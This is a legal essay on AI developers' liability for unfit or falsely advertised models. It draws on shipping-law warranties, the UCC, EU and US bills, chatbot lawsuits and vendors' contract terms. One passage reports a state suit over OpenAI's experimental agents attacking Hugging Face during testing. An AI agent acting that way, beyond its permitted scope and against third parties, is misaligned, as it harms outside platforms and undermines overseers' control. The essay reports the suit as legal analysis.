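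The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for American states from July 2026, relies on the argument about knowledge. Its findings state that frontier developers have "functionally exclusive access" to the design choices, training data and test results that determine whether a model is reasonably safe. The bill would treat a frontier model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer, and it would void contract terms that waive claims under the Act. Developers would have to keep test records and logs for six years, and a court could draw an adverse inference if they failed to produce them, much as the court in *The Southwark* held the missing temperature log against the shipowner. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model "acted autonomously", so Teare's distinction between a software defect and an error by the AI itself would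 not help it escape liability.

The bill is still less strict than the shipowner's warranty. Courts would apply a state's existing tests for a defective product and would consider whether the developer's testing was "reasonable in scope, rigor, and independence", so the developer's care would still matter. (The AI LEAD Act, a bill in the US Senate, has a separate ground for liability without fault.) The Future of Life Institute also excludes any model that serves only a single, well-defined task in a constrained setting. The code-review model might fall within that exception, although a shipowner's warranty was clearest when the ship had one job.

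### Fitness warranties already in force

Buyers can already enforce the Uniform Commercial Code's two implied warranties without proving that the seller was at fault. Section 2-314, the warranty of merchantability, requires goods to be "fit for the ordinary purposes for which such goods are used". Section 2-315 protects a buyer who relies on the seller's expertise, if the seller has "reason to know any particular purpose for which the goods are required".

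According to *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, compensation for breach comes to roughly the value of the sale, which seems too low for a business loss. Section 2-715 also lets a buyer recover losses that result from needs the seller had reason to know about, if the buyer could not reasonably have prevented those losses. A developer that sells a tool for finding security flaws knows what attackers do with the flaws the tool misses, so the buyer could at least argue for the $4 million unless the contract ruled it out.

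Some lawyers think the fitness warranty is a poor rule even for ordinary goods. Brain (2020), in *The Unnecessary Implied Warranty of Fitness for a Particular Purpose*, imagines a diver buying a watch. In one version, the shopkeeper recommends a watch and mentions that it is watertight to 200 feet, and the diver replies that this is what she needs. In the other, the diver says she needs a watch that is watertight to 200 feet, and the shopkeeper recommends the same one. The first conversation creates an express warranty and the second an implied one, so a disclaimer in the small print can defeat the diver's claim only if she mentioned the depth first. Brain calls this distinction nonsense. He adds that courts have struggled for almost a century to decide which implied warranty governs when the buyer's particular purpose is also the ordinary one.

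He would abolish section 2-315 and treat the shopkeeper's recommendation as an express promise, which would give buyers more protection. This would help a company that had described its web application to the developer's sales staff and bought what they recommended. It would do little for a customer who signs up on a website without telling anyone what it needs, because that customer can rely only on the purpose the developer declared to everyone.

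George Priest's *A Theory of the Consumer Product Warranty* (1981) contains a more basic criticism. A warranty is partly an insurance policy, and if everyone gets the same one, people who use a product lightly pay for the losses of people who use it hard. A compulsory warranty on the code reviewer would make the hobbyist help pay to protect banks. Shipowners had less of this problem because they charged different freight for flour and beef, and a developer could likewise charge more for warranted use if it knew which customers wanted it.

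The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 includes a fitness warranty written specifically for software and other digital content, defined as "data which are produced and supplied in digital form". The content must be of satisfactory quality, which includes being fit for the purposes for which people usually buy content of that kind. If the consumer has told the trader about a particular purpose, the content must normally be "reasonably fit for that purpose". The trader cannot exclude these terms. But a fault does not count against the quality of the content if the trader specifically drew the consumer's attention to it before the contract, so a developer that frankly disclosed a model's weaknesses would have some protection, provided that the disclosure reached the buyer.

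The Act protects only individuals acting wholly or mainly outside their trade or profession, so it does not cover the code-review customer, which is a business. That customer might do better under the common law. In *St Albans City and District Council v International Computers Ltd* (1996), a supplier's program overstated the number of people who would pay a local tax, so the council set the rate too low. Sir Iain Glidewell thought that a program was not goods unless it came on a disk or something similar, but that the common law would still imply a term that it was reasonably fit for its intended purpose. He did not need to decide the point, and a contract can exclude such a term, but he was applying something very like the rule in *Lyon v Mells* to software without relying on a statute.

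### Unfit models and dangerous ones

A model can perform poorly without being dangerous, and the reverse is also true. Warranties of fitness deal mainly with poor performance and product liability with danger. The US Supreme Court separated the two in a shipping case, *East River Steamship Corp v Transamerica Delaval* (1986), in which turbines on several supertankers broke down and damaged only themselves. The companies that had chartered the ships sued the manufacturer in tort for repairs and lost income. The court held that a disappointed commercial buyer must rely on its warranty, because otherwise contract law would "drown in a sea of tort".

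The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, is on the danger side of that line. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants will rely on national statutes, which member states must pass by that date and which can differ on a few points. The directive names software as a product, and its recitals include software used through the cloud. A product is defective if it does not provide "the safety that a person is entitled to expect", whether or not the manufacturer was careless, and no contract can exclude the liability.

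A business that lost $4 million because of a missed flaw could recover nothing under the directive. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not purely for professional use, and the destruction or corruption of data that they do not use professionally. The directive is also less strict than the old shipping rule, which made the owner of the Glenfruin liable for a hidden defect in a weld. Under the directive, a manufacturer normally has a defence if scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although a member state may withhold that defence.

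### Goods, digital content or a service

The main legal obstacle to a fitness warranty for AI is that most customers never receive a model. They send text or code to the developer's computers and get an answer back. The Uniform Commercial Code defines goods as movable things, and Fortnow and Kim conclude that AI software alone would not qualify, though a robot or a car would. When a contract mixes goods and services, most courts ask which was its predominant purpose. The Code's 2022 amendments adopted a version of that test, but it doesn't help much when the customer receives nothing movable.

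A supplier of services usually promises only to take care. Under the UK's Consumer Rights Act, a trader must perform a service "with reasonable care and skill", so calling a hosted model a service instead of digital content would replace a strict duty with a fault-based one. The same change occurred when a duty of due diligence replaced the common-law warranty of seaworthiness.

On the approach taken in *The Southwark*, the hosted model should carry the same warranty as the downloaded one. There is a respectable argument for calling the hosted model a service, since the customer sends in its own code and receives a report, as it would from a security consultant, and the law does not make consultants guarantee results. But a consultant exercises judgment for one client, whereas the developer prepares a single model in advance and supplies it to everyone. A customer who runs the same model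 on its own machine is exposed to the same blind spot. The court in *The Southwark* rejected a similar argument about refrigeration because the owner had offered the equipment for that purpose and controlled it.

Courts can reach this result without deciding that a model is movable. Fortnow and Kim note that many courts apply the Code by analogy, and quote one that refused to submit to "the tyranny of labels". In Europe, the Digital Content Directive of 2019 largely removes the problem for consumers by requiring both digital content and digital services to be fit for their normal purposes. Both routes have limits for the code-review customer, which is not a consumer and cannot be sure before it sues that a court will apply the Code by analogy.

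### The chatbot cases

American courts have faced a similar question in product liability, where a claimant must show that the thing that hurt them was a product. Courts have typically treated software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), and it is unclear how far this applies to language models. In *Garcia v Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued over the death of her son, who had used an app to talk to AI characters. The company relied on the traditional view that software is a service, but a federal court in Florida rejected it because the complaint was about defects in the app's design (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026).

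The court held narrowly that the app was a product for claims that arose from defects in it "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", a passage McGuireWoods quotes. K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) points out that the court also allowed claims against an upstream technology provider, which matters to any developer whose model reaches the public inside someone else's product. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* presents the decision as a sign that courts are increasingly willing to treat AI software as a product, while Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* presents it as leaving the question open. The second reading is safer because the court was deciding only whether the case could continue, it refused to certify an early appeal, and Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026.

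The distinction between the app and the ideas within it would make the code-review customer's claim harder, because the customer is complaining about a report that listed no serious flaws, and a report looks like expression. In an older case, *Winter v G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and a federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. But the court accepted that aeronautical charts could be products, because pilots use them as technical tools, and remarked in passing that the same might be true of software that fails to produce the result it was designed for. A code reviewer is also a technical tool, which makes it much more like the charts than the encyclopedia.

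No later decision seems to have settled the matter for chatbots. Two 2026 rulings in suits against OpenAI were procedural. In February a California court brought together twelve suits over suicides and other psychological harm as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In April a federal judge refused to pause a separate wrongful-death suit, *Lyons v OpenAI*, while the state cases proceeded. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that he doubted the state cases would resolve all the issues.

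Developers still contest the product label. Google argued in May that a chatbot's changing outputs are not suited to product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* describes suits over a 2025 mass shooting in which OpenAI has told a Florida court that ChatGPT cannot be a product.

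Some new lawsuits against OpenAI depend more on what the company told people than on whether ChatGPT is a product. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued on 14 October 2026, mainly alleging that the company made unfounded claims of safety. Strict liability also compensates people only to the extent that the defendant can pay. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Character.AI, once valued at a billion dollars, has declared bankruptcy.

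### What the rule would do for the missed flaw

Even if a legislature removed these obstacles and gave the code-review customer a no-fault warranty that no contract could exclude, a model with a true miss rate of about 1.2% would still count as fit. The customer would therefore recover nothing under the warranty or in negligence.

The two rules give different results if the model has the blind spot imagined earlier, a listed flaw type that it nearly always misses and that the tests barely covered. A developer who had sampled sensibly would defeat a negligence claim but would have to pay under the warranty. The customer would still need to prove that the model nearly always misses that type, by running the released model on many more flaws of the same kind.

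Every other customer's copy of the model would have the same blind spot. The Caledonia's shaft delayed one ship's cargo, whereas a single judgment against the developer could encourage claims from everyone whose application contained that type of flaw. This risk gives the developer a good reason to look harder for flaws before release, but it also means that a small AI company could be ruined by a rule that was only an annoyance to shipowners.

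### Seamen, longshoremen and people outside the contract

The cargo owner's warranty depended on a contract of carriage, but American courts later gave seamen a similar right. In *The Osceola* (1903), the US Supreme Court accepted that a seaman could recover from the shipowner for injuries caused by an unseaworthy ship. By the 1940s the court had made clear that this liability did not depend on negligence.

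*Seas Shipping Co v Sieracki* (1946) extended the right beyond the crew. Sieracki was a longshoreman, a dock worker who loads and unloads ships, employed by an independent stevedoring company. A boom fell on him when a shackle with a hidden forging flaw broke. The shipowner argued that it had no contract with him, but Justice Rutledge replied that the duty was "essentially a species of liability without fault" and did not depend on a contract. He reasoned that longshoremen now did work that seamen had traditionally done and faced the same dangers, and that an owner should not be able to shed its duty by hiring a contractor. He also thought the owner could spread the cost among those who used its ships. Chief Justice Stone dissented, arguing that seamen had special protection because they lived under a ship's discipline and could not leave the ship at sea, while longshoremen went home at night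 and already had a statutory compensation scheme.

The Supreme Court confirmed how strict the duty was in *Mitchell v Trawler Racer* (1960). A fisherman had slipped on a rail covered in slime and fish remains while leaving his boat, and the trial judge told the jury that the owner was liable only if the slime had been there long enough for somebody to notice it. The Court held that notice was irrelevant, even for a temporary hazard. But it also said the owner owed only "a vessel reasonably suitable for her intended service", which is close to what cargo owners were owed.

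In two other cases, the court distinguished an unfit ship from a mistake aboard a fit one. In *Boudoin v Lykes Bros Steamship Co* (1955), a crew member attacked a shipmate with a bottle, and the court held that a seaman of unusually savage disposition can make a ship unseaworthy. In *Usner v Luckenbach Overseas Corp* (1971), a winch operator lowered a sling too far and too fast, and the court held that a single careless act did not make the ship unseaworthy. This distinction between a lasting tendency and an isolated slip is more useful for AI models than Teare's, because it can be applied without deciding whether a neural network has a defect apart from its mistakes.

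In 1972 Congress ended longshoremen's right to sue shipowners for unseaworthiness, though seamen kept theirs. Shipowners who paid injured longshoremen had been recovering the money from the stevedoring companies that employed them, so employers were paying indirectly for accidents that the compensation scheme was supposed to cover in full. The new law raised compensation payments and ended those recoveries. Longshoremen could still sue a ship for negligence, but the ship's liability "shall not be based upon the warranty of seaworthiness".

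This history supports some third parties' claims more than others. Someone whom a model physically injures, such as a patient who receives the wrong dose, is in a position quite similar to Sieracki's, since they cannot inspect the danger and have no contract with the developer. The 1972 law is weak evidence against giving them a no-fault claim, because Congress was improving a compensation scheme that longshoremen already had, and people harmed by AI generally have no such scheme.

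Suppose that the attacker who found the missed flaw also stole the records of people who use the customer's web application. These users had no contract with the developer either, but their loss is mostly financial and there may be millions of them. Their loss also depends heavily on how the customer stored their data and whether it relied on one tool to protect it. The seamen's cases never extended to claims like these. The users' natural claim is against the customer, which chose the code reviewer and held their records. If the model was unfit, the customer could then try to recover what it paid them from the developer under its own warranty, as shipowners once recovered from stevedores.

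## The view that developers should be bound only by what they state

The US Supreme Court ruled that a hidden defect did not excuse the owner of the Edwin I Morrison, which sailed under an express promise of soundness, or the owner of the Caledonia, which did not. A narrower rule for AI developers would follow only the first ruling. A developer that made a false factual claim about a model would pay for the resulting loss however careful it had been, but courts would not hold it to claims it had not made.

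The best argument for this rule is that the developer chose to make the claim. The developer of the code-review model published a miss rate because a figure helps to sell the tool, and some customers presumably relied on that figure when they bought it. If the true rate is higher, the developer has taken money for something it did not deliver, and only the developer had the test results. Fuller's distinction between a ship that is fit and an owner who has honestly tried to make it so applies at least as well to an explicit promise.

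The rule also spares judges from having to decide what a general-purpose model is for and how often it may fail, as an implied warranty of fitness would require. They would probably decide badly. The judges in *The Southwark* could say what a refrigerated steamer ought to do because there was an established trade in chilled beef. There is no such trade to consult for a model that drafts contracts for one customer and debugs software for the next, so a court would have to guess at a tolerable error rate. It can apply a stated limit such as "at most 2% of flaws of the listed types" without guessing. It also matters little whether a hosted model counts as goods, since a promise in a contract for services is binding too.

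### How a statement becomes a warranty

Under section 2-313 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a seller can create an express warranty through a factual statement, a promise, a description of the goods or a sample. The seller does not have to use the word "warrant" or intend to give a warranty. A warranty must be part of the basis of the bargain, but under the Code's official comments, what a seller says about the goods is presumed to meet this requirement unless there is good reason to think otherwise. The developer would have such a reason if a customer bought the code reviewer before the 2% figure appeared.

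The section excludes statements about the value of the goods and "merely the seller's opinion or commendation", which lawyers call puffery. In *Royal Business Machines v Lorraine Corp* (1980), a federal appeals case about photocopiers, the court asked whether the seller had asserted a fact that the buyer did not know or had given an opinion on something that the buyer could judge equally well. The court thought the seller's statements that the machines were of high quality and seldom needed repairs were too general to be warranties. But the seller had also said that one model would need a service call only every 7,000 to 9,000 copies, which was specific enough that it could be a warranty.

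By that test, most of the language in launch announcements creates no warranty. OpenAI's description of Sol as "efficient" and "versatile" is much like the remark about high-quality photocopiers. But a customer has little chance of judging for itself how often a model fails, so a developer could hardly claim that a published miss rate was only an opinion.

A developer cannot easily withdraw an express warranty in the small print either. Under section 2-316, a disclaimer has no effect to the extent that it contradicts the warranty and a court cannot reasonably reconcile the two. But if a written contract states that it is the whole agreement, a court may refuse to consider an earlier claim on a web page.

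### "Level 4" and "fully driverless"

A recent ruling on technical claims comes from securities law. In October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and dragged her about 20 feet. GM investors sued for fraud, alleging that executives of both companies had exaggerated what the cars could do. In *In re General Motors Company Securities Litigation* (2025), also known as *Shamoon v General Motors*, Judge Shalina Kumar of the federal court in eastern Michigan decided which claims could go ahead. She read each statement as a reasonable investor would have.

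Executives had called the cars "fully driverless". The investors took this to mean that the cars drove without human help, and they alleged that Cruise had 1.5 workers per vehicle, who stepped in every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kumar rejected that reading because the companies had repeatedly explained that they meant a car with no safety driver inside, and Cruise had disclosed its remote operators. The phrase was true in that sense, so she dismissed the claims based on it.

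Executives had also called the cars "Level 4", a grade in the Society of Automotive Engineers' classification of automated driving. A Level 4 system must do all the driving in the conditions its makers designed it for. When it cannot continue, it must bring the car to a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The investors alleged that remote operators directed the driving 2–4% of the time and that cars often failed in the middle of traffic and blocked emergency vehicles. If so, the cars met neither requirement. Kumar let the claims about "Level 4" proceed against Cruise and two of its executives.

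The executives' choice of name did not change the cars, but by calling them "Level 4" they adopted an existing test, and the judge could check the allegations against each of its requirements. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) concludes that companies are safer using "plain, nontechnical language" in public. (It also says that Cruise argued the two terms were interchangeable, but according to the opinion, the investors argued this.) Plain words are not always safe, though. A former Cruise chief executive had said that the cars operated with "the human out of the loop", and Kumar held that the investors had adequately alleged that this was false.

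A claim can also be easy to understand but hard to disprove. Kumar dismissed the claims about cars "safer than a human driver" because the investors described the cars' erratic driving but gave no facts about how people drive. A customer who sued over OpenAI's heading about outputs that "match industry standards" would have the same problem unless they could show what the standard was.

The developer of the code-review model could commit itself as Cruise did by saying that its tool covers the OWASP Top Ten. OWASP, a software security foundation, publishes this list of the ten most serious risks to web applications. A court could look up what each entry includes, and the developer could not later claim to have meant something narrower. Claims about safety are harder to check this way because, as Pao and colleagues point out, the AI industry has not yet agreed on standard definitions for governance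 and transparency.

The investors in the Cruise case had bought shares rather than cars, and Kumar was deciding only whether they had alleged enough to continue. They also had to show that each speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about it. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, and two colleagues had also described the cars as Level 4, but Kumar dismissed those claims because nothing suggested that they knew how often the remote operators took over. Under a warranty, their ignorance would not have mattered. Bloomberg Law's *GM, Executives Escape Investors' Claims Over Cruise Robotaxis* (2026) reports that GM and the three executives have since left the case altogether. Law360's case page for *Shamoon v General Motors* records that the investors asked the court in June 2026 to certify them as a class.

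### The AI LEAD Act and the Illinois bills

The *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would make AI developers liable under federal law for harm caused by a product's failure to conform to an express warranty. They would also be liable for harm caused by careless design, careless instructions or warnings, or a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous. Claimants would have to prove carelessness only for the design and the instructions or warnings. The bill goes further than the rule discussed here, because a developer that had said nothing could still be liable for a dangerous defect. But a legislature could enact the warranty ground by itself.

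The bill defines an express warranty more widely than the Commercial Code does. Its definition covers "any material, positive statement, affirmation of fact, promise, or description" of the product. It does not exclude opinions, and claimants do not have to show that the statement was part of a bargain or even that they read it. A patient might therefore be able to rely on what a developer told a hospital. The wider definition probably matters less for sales talk, such as calling a model versatile, because claimants still have to prove that the product did not conform to the statement, and it is hard to say when a model is not versatile.

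Financial injury counts as harm under the bill, so the code-review customer's $4 million would qualify. It is less clear whether the customer, a company, could sue. The enforcement section gives that right to attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals, and the definition of a "person" lists corporations separately from individuals. Leaving out companies may be a drafting slip, because the heading of the liability section refers to "harm to business or consumer".

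Developers could not remove these rights by contract. The bill makes a term unenforceable if it waives a right, rules out a forum or procedure, or "unreasonably limits liability". An "as is" clause would presumably be unenforceable, but a reasonable cap on damages might be allowed.

The sponsors presented the bill mainly as protection for children. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, Hawley compares a harmful AI product to a toy car that breaks and injures a child. The legislative tracker BillTrack50 shows no action on the bill since it went to the Judiciary Committee on 29 September 2025. PolicyRisk, another tracker, lists two cosponsors who joined in March 2026 but no votes. The bill will lapse unless it passes before this Congress ends in early January 2027. A House Democrat has since proposed a separate draft that would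 make it easier to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

Two Illinois bills from February 2026 copy much of this structure. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026) repeats the federal definition of an express warranty almost word for word but makes warranty claims much harder to prove. Claimants must show that they reasonably relied on a statement of material fact about the product's safety, which excludes general praise, and that the developer was careless in giving the warranty. A careful developer would therefore owe nothing for a false claim, so the warranty ground is really a negligence rule. The bill also joins its grounds on design, warnings and warranty with "and", so on a literal reading a claimant would have to prove all of them. It does not impose strict liability for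 defects or ban waivers. The synopsis of the other bill, the *AI Product Liability Act* (2026), describes the same grounds.

### Laws against false statements

Some states punish certain false statements by AI developers without turning them into warranties. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, forbids developers of the most powerful models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also forbids the larger ones to misstate whether they are following their own published safety frameworks. Statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. Penalties for large developers can reach $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can seek them. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that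 the law was tougher before the technology industry lobbied against it, and its headline mentions the loss of liability provisions.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have to publish a safety framework and, by the time they deploy a model, a transparency report, which can be a system card. They will also have to send regulators confidential summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, normally every three months. Pao and colleagues note that these summaries must not be materially false or misleading. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Congress could still displace both laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that a draft under negotiation in the Senate would override state AI laws.

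Neither law would help the code-review customer. Any fine goes to the state, and the relevant statements are about catastrophes, which California defines as single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A false claim about a security tool's miss rate is well outside that definition.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance rather than SB 53. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns a July attack by OpenAI's experimental agents on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI had assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring. Bonta alleges that these assurances were misleading and that the company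 did not follow its own policies. According to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026), OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major lab has identified. The disputed assurances are about how OpenAI ran its tests, so a win for Bonta would not establish that a model has to perform as advertised.

Florida's suit against OpenAI, filed in June 2026, is closer to the question of fitness. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that the company falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe and played down its "dangerous errors". According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the complaint cites an international study in which chatbots made errors or misrepresented the news in about 45% of answers about world events. Even an error rate that high makes a statement false only if OpenAI claimed to do better.

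Regulators have found it easier to act against companies that published numbers. Workado advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The Federal Trade Commission alleged in 2025 that independent tests had found it 53% accurate on general text, and that the company had trained it to classify academic writing. Workado accepted an order that forbids it to make accuracy claims unless it has reliable evidence at the time. Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals software for summarising patient records, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000. The Texas attorney general alleged that its figures were probably inaccurate. In a 2024 settlement the company, which denied wrongdoing, agreed to explain what any such figure measured and how the company had calculated it. These cases are the nearest real equivalents of the 2% claim, though neither settlement compensated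 customers.

### Applying the standards to the 2% claim

A warranty has to be true. SB 53 allows a false statement if the developer honestly and reasonably believed it, and the Commission's rule about evidence is similar. A speaker commits securities fraud only if they knew the statement was false or were reckless about whether it was true.

Suppose the code-review model misses 5% of the listed flaws because customers' applications contain subtler ones than the 500 test cases did. The developer has then breached an express warranty. Whether it reasonably believed the 2% figure depends on how it chose the test cases and whether 6 misses in 500 are enough to support the claim. If it had worked hard to make the cases realistic, its belief might well be reasonable, and it would owe nothing under a rule like SB 53's. If it had used textbook examples to save money, its belief would be honest but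 unreasonable. It would be guilty of fraud only if it had known the figure was wrong, for instance because an engineer had measured 5% on customers' code and the company had published 2% anyway.

When a developer volunteers a figure to sell a product, the right standard seems to be whether the figure is true. A developer that is unsure about 2% can publish 3%, or say only that the model missed 6 of 500 test cases. The owners of the Caledonia could not adjust their promise in this way, because the law imposed it on them. If a developer only needed a reasonable belief in its figure, the customer would also have to find out how the developer chose its tests, which is much of what makes negligence so hard to prove.

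Even under the strict standard, the customer might not recover the $4 million, because it has to show that the breach caused the loss, and a model that kept the promise could still have missed this flaw. Suppose a compliant model would have caught everything the actual model caught, and some of what it missed. The chance that it would have caught this flaw is then the true miss rate minus the promised ceiling, divided by the true miss rate. With a true rate of 5% that is 3/5, so the customer probably wins. With a true rate of 3% it is only 1/3, and a court that asks whether the breach more likely than not caused the loss would reject the claim. To pass that test, the customer needs a true rate above 4%, double the promised ceiling. Otherwise, it could claim the difference in value between the tool it was promised and the one it received, which is probably a small part of the subscription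 price.

### Developers who say less

The main objection to the rule is that developers can avoid liability by saying less, and lawyers already advise them to be careful. Pao and colleagues tell companies to check their statements to investors for words such as "all" and "fully", which can turn a general message into a testable claim. The code-review developer could replace its 2% figure with a claim that the tool "finds the flaws that matter". Customers would then know less about the tool and have no warranty.

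Lawmakers can respond by requiring disclosure. SB 53 already requires developers to publish a new frontier model's intended uses, which amounts to a declared purpose. The Illinois design requirements bill would encourage a fuller statement. To gain a presumption that a product is not defective, a company would have to include in the product's terms a data sheet covering intended uses and adversarial testing results, which deployers could rely on for "fit-for-use" decisions. If a developer specifies no intended use, the AI LEAD Act would have a court infer one from the target market and the manner of distribution. The Act applies the inferred use only to decide whether a deployer has modified or misused the product, but the same inference could supply a declared purpose for a warranty.

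None of these measures would require an error rate for a stated purpose. A legislature could require one, though developers might challenge the law. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is challenging in court a California statute that requires developers to describe their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the statute while the case continues, partly because consumers could use the information to judge a model's quality. xAI has appealed that decision.

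Compulsory disclosure also weakens the argument from choice. A developer that publishes an error rate because the law requires it has not chosen to promise anything, and holding it strictly to that figure would be close to imposing an implied warranty. It would be reasonable to apply a softer standard to compelled statements, as SB 53 does with its good-faith exception, and to require strict truth from figures that developers volunteer to make sales. The two could quickly become hard to tell apart, since a marketing department can copy a number from a compulsory report.

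A developer cannot disclose a weakness it has not noticed. Suppose the model has the blind spot imagined earlier, and the flaw type it nearly always misses makes up 1 in 200 of the listed flaws in customers' code. The blind spot adds only about half a percentage point to the overall miss rate. If the model misses 1.2% of everything else, the total is about 1.7%, and the published ceiling of 2% is still true. A customer whose application had that type of flaw could recover under an implied warranty of fitness, but not under a rule that binds developers only to what they state, unless a court read the 2% as a promise about each type of flaw separately.

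## The view that fitness should be left to the contract

A customer who can prove that a published 2% miss rate is false may still recover very little, because the contract can cap the developer's liability at a year's fees. Some people think the law should allow such caps because a developer and its customers can decide for themselves what the developer promises about a model and what it owes for breaking that promise. They think courts should enforce whatever the parties agreed. Anyone who holds this view has to oppose the AI LEAD Act's ban on waivers.

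Shipping law gives this view some support. Liner companies' exclusions eventually led to the Hague Rules, which are compulsory for cargo carried under bills of lading but do not apply to charterparties, the contracts by which a merchant hires a ship. An owner and a charterer can still agree, in clear enough words, that the owner gives no warranty of seaworthiness. Charterers are usually businesses that negotiate through brokers, whereas a shipper with a few crates has to accept the line's printed form. AI developers likewise have some business customers who negotiate their contracts and others who have to accept standard terms.

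### Prices, uses and trials

The case for this view starts from George Priest's objection that a uniform warranty makes light users pay for heavy ones. Suppose 10,000 customers use the code-review model, and in a typical year one of them loses $4 million because the model was unfit. If the developer had to cover that loss and charged everyone the same, each customer's yearly bill would rise by $400. A bank would think this cheap, but for a hobbyist who pays $240 a year, the price would more than double for protection worth almost nothing to a hobby website. If the parties can settle by contract who bears the risk, the developer can sell a cheap version without a warranty and a more expensive one with it.

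A business can also try the model on its own work. Since nobody knows which real flaws a model has missed, the business could plant 100 known flaws in a copy of its application and count how many the model reports. The Uniform Commercial Code gives such trials some weight. Under section 2-316, a buyer who examined the goods as fully as it wished, or refused to examine them, has no implied warranty against defects that the examination should have revealed. But a trial would reveal the blind spot imagined earlier only if the business planted that type of flaw.

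A further problem with a general-purpose model is that nobody can name the use its developer should warrant. EM Law (2026), an English firm that advises on software contracts, similarly says that suppliers cannot fully understand every customer's needs. It adds that a supplier whose tool "works wonders in a niche area" should arguably give stronger protection than one whose product has many uses. By that reasoning, OpenAI has a good excuse for not warranting that Sol is fit for "everyday work", but the developer of the code reviewer has a poor excuse for not warranting its tool.

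In *ProCD v Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals case about a licence packed inside a software box, Judge Frank Easterbrook gave the best-known judicial defence of software sellers' standard terms. He treated the terms as part of the product, like its other features, and thought competition among sellers protected buyers better than judges rewriting the terms would.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agree to

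OpenAI has promised its business customers more than Anthropic does. In the May 2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI warrants that its services "will conform in all material respects with the Documentation", which it defines to include documentation it makes publicly available. An older version, the *Business Terms*, contains the same promise. A system card is public and documents a model, so a customer could argue that OpenAI warrants the results in it. OpenAI could reply that "documentation" means technical instructions, as it does in a rule about the programming interface in OpenAI's *Service Terms*.

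If the code-review developer had used the May 2025 terms and put its 2% figure in its public documentation, the customer would have a decent claim that the figure was a warranty. The developer would point to another clause, which disclaims any guarantee of accurate output. The two clauses are compatible if the developer promises how often its reports will miss a flaw without promising that any one report is right. It may be long before anyone knows whether this argument works, because the agreement sends disputes to private arbitration, which produces few public rulings.

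Even if the customer won, it would recover little. The agreement excludes consequential losses and caps each side's total liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, unless there was gross negligence or wilful misconduct. A customer that pays $30,000 a year could recover at most $30,000 of its $4 million. The January 2026 version keeps the 12-month cap, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms.

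Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* contain no promise about documentation. Anthropic warrants only that it has authority to make the contract and that doing so will not violate its own corporate rules. It supplies its services and their outputs "as is", and counts documentation as part of the services. The terms also supersede any other understanding about the services, so a customer would struggle to rely on a system card. Anthropic requires customers to judge whether outputs suit their purpose, and to warn their own users not to rely on factual statements without checking them. Anthropic's liability is also capped at 12 months' fees. The cap applies to negligence and strict product liability as well as contract claims, with no exception for gross negligence.

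According to ConductAtlas, Google Cloud disclaims all warranties as far as the law allows and caps its liability at 12 months' fees, or $5,000 for free services. Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* also restrict customers to using these products for evaluation and testing, unless Google agrees otherwise or the product is on a list of exceptions.

OpenAI and Anthropic give consumers no warranty of fitness under their American terms. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) cap its liability at the greater of $100 and the last 12 months' fees. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) set the same cap but count only six months' fees. Google's general terms, as Fortnow and Kim quoted them in 2023, disclaimed any warranty of accuracy or reliability and capped the company's liability at the greater of $200 and the fees paid.

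OpenAI and Anthropic each promise to cover a business customer's liability if someone claims that the developer's services infringe their intellectual property, and neither applies the 12-month cap to this promise. Supporters of freedom of contract can fairly cite it as evidence that developers will accept a serious risk when enough customers worry about it. A large customer could also negotiate its own warranty, since a signed order form overrides OpenAI's standard agreement. But neither company's standard terms offer similar protection against errors in a model's work.

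### When a disclaimer holds

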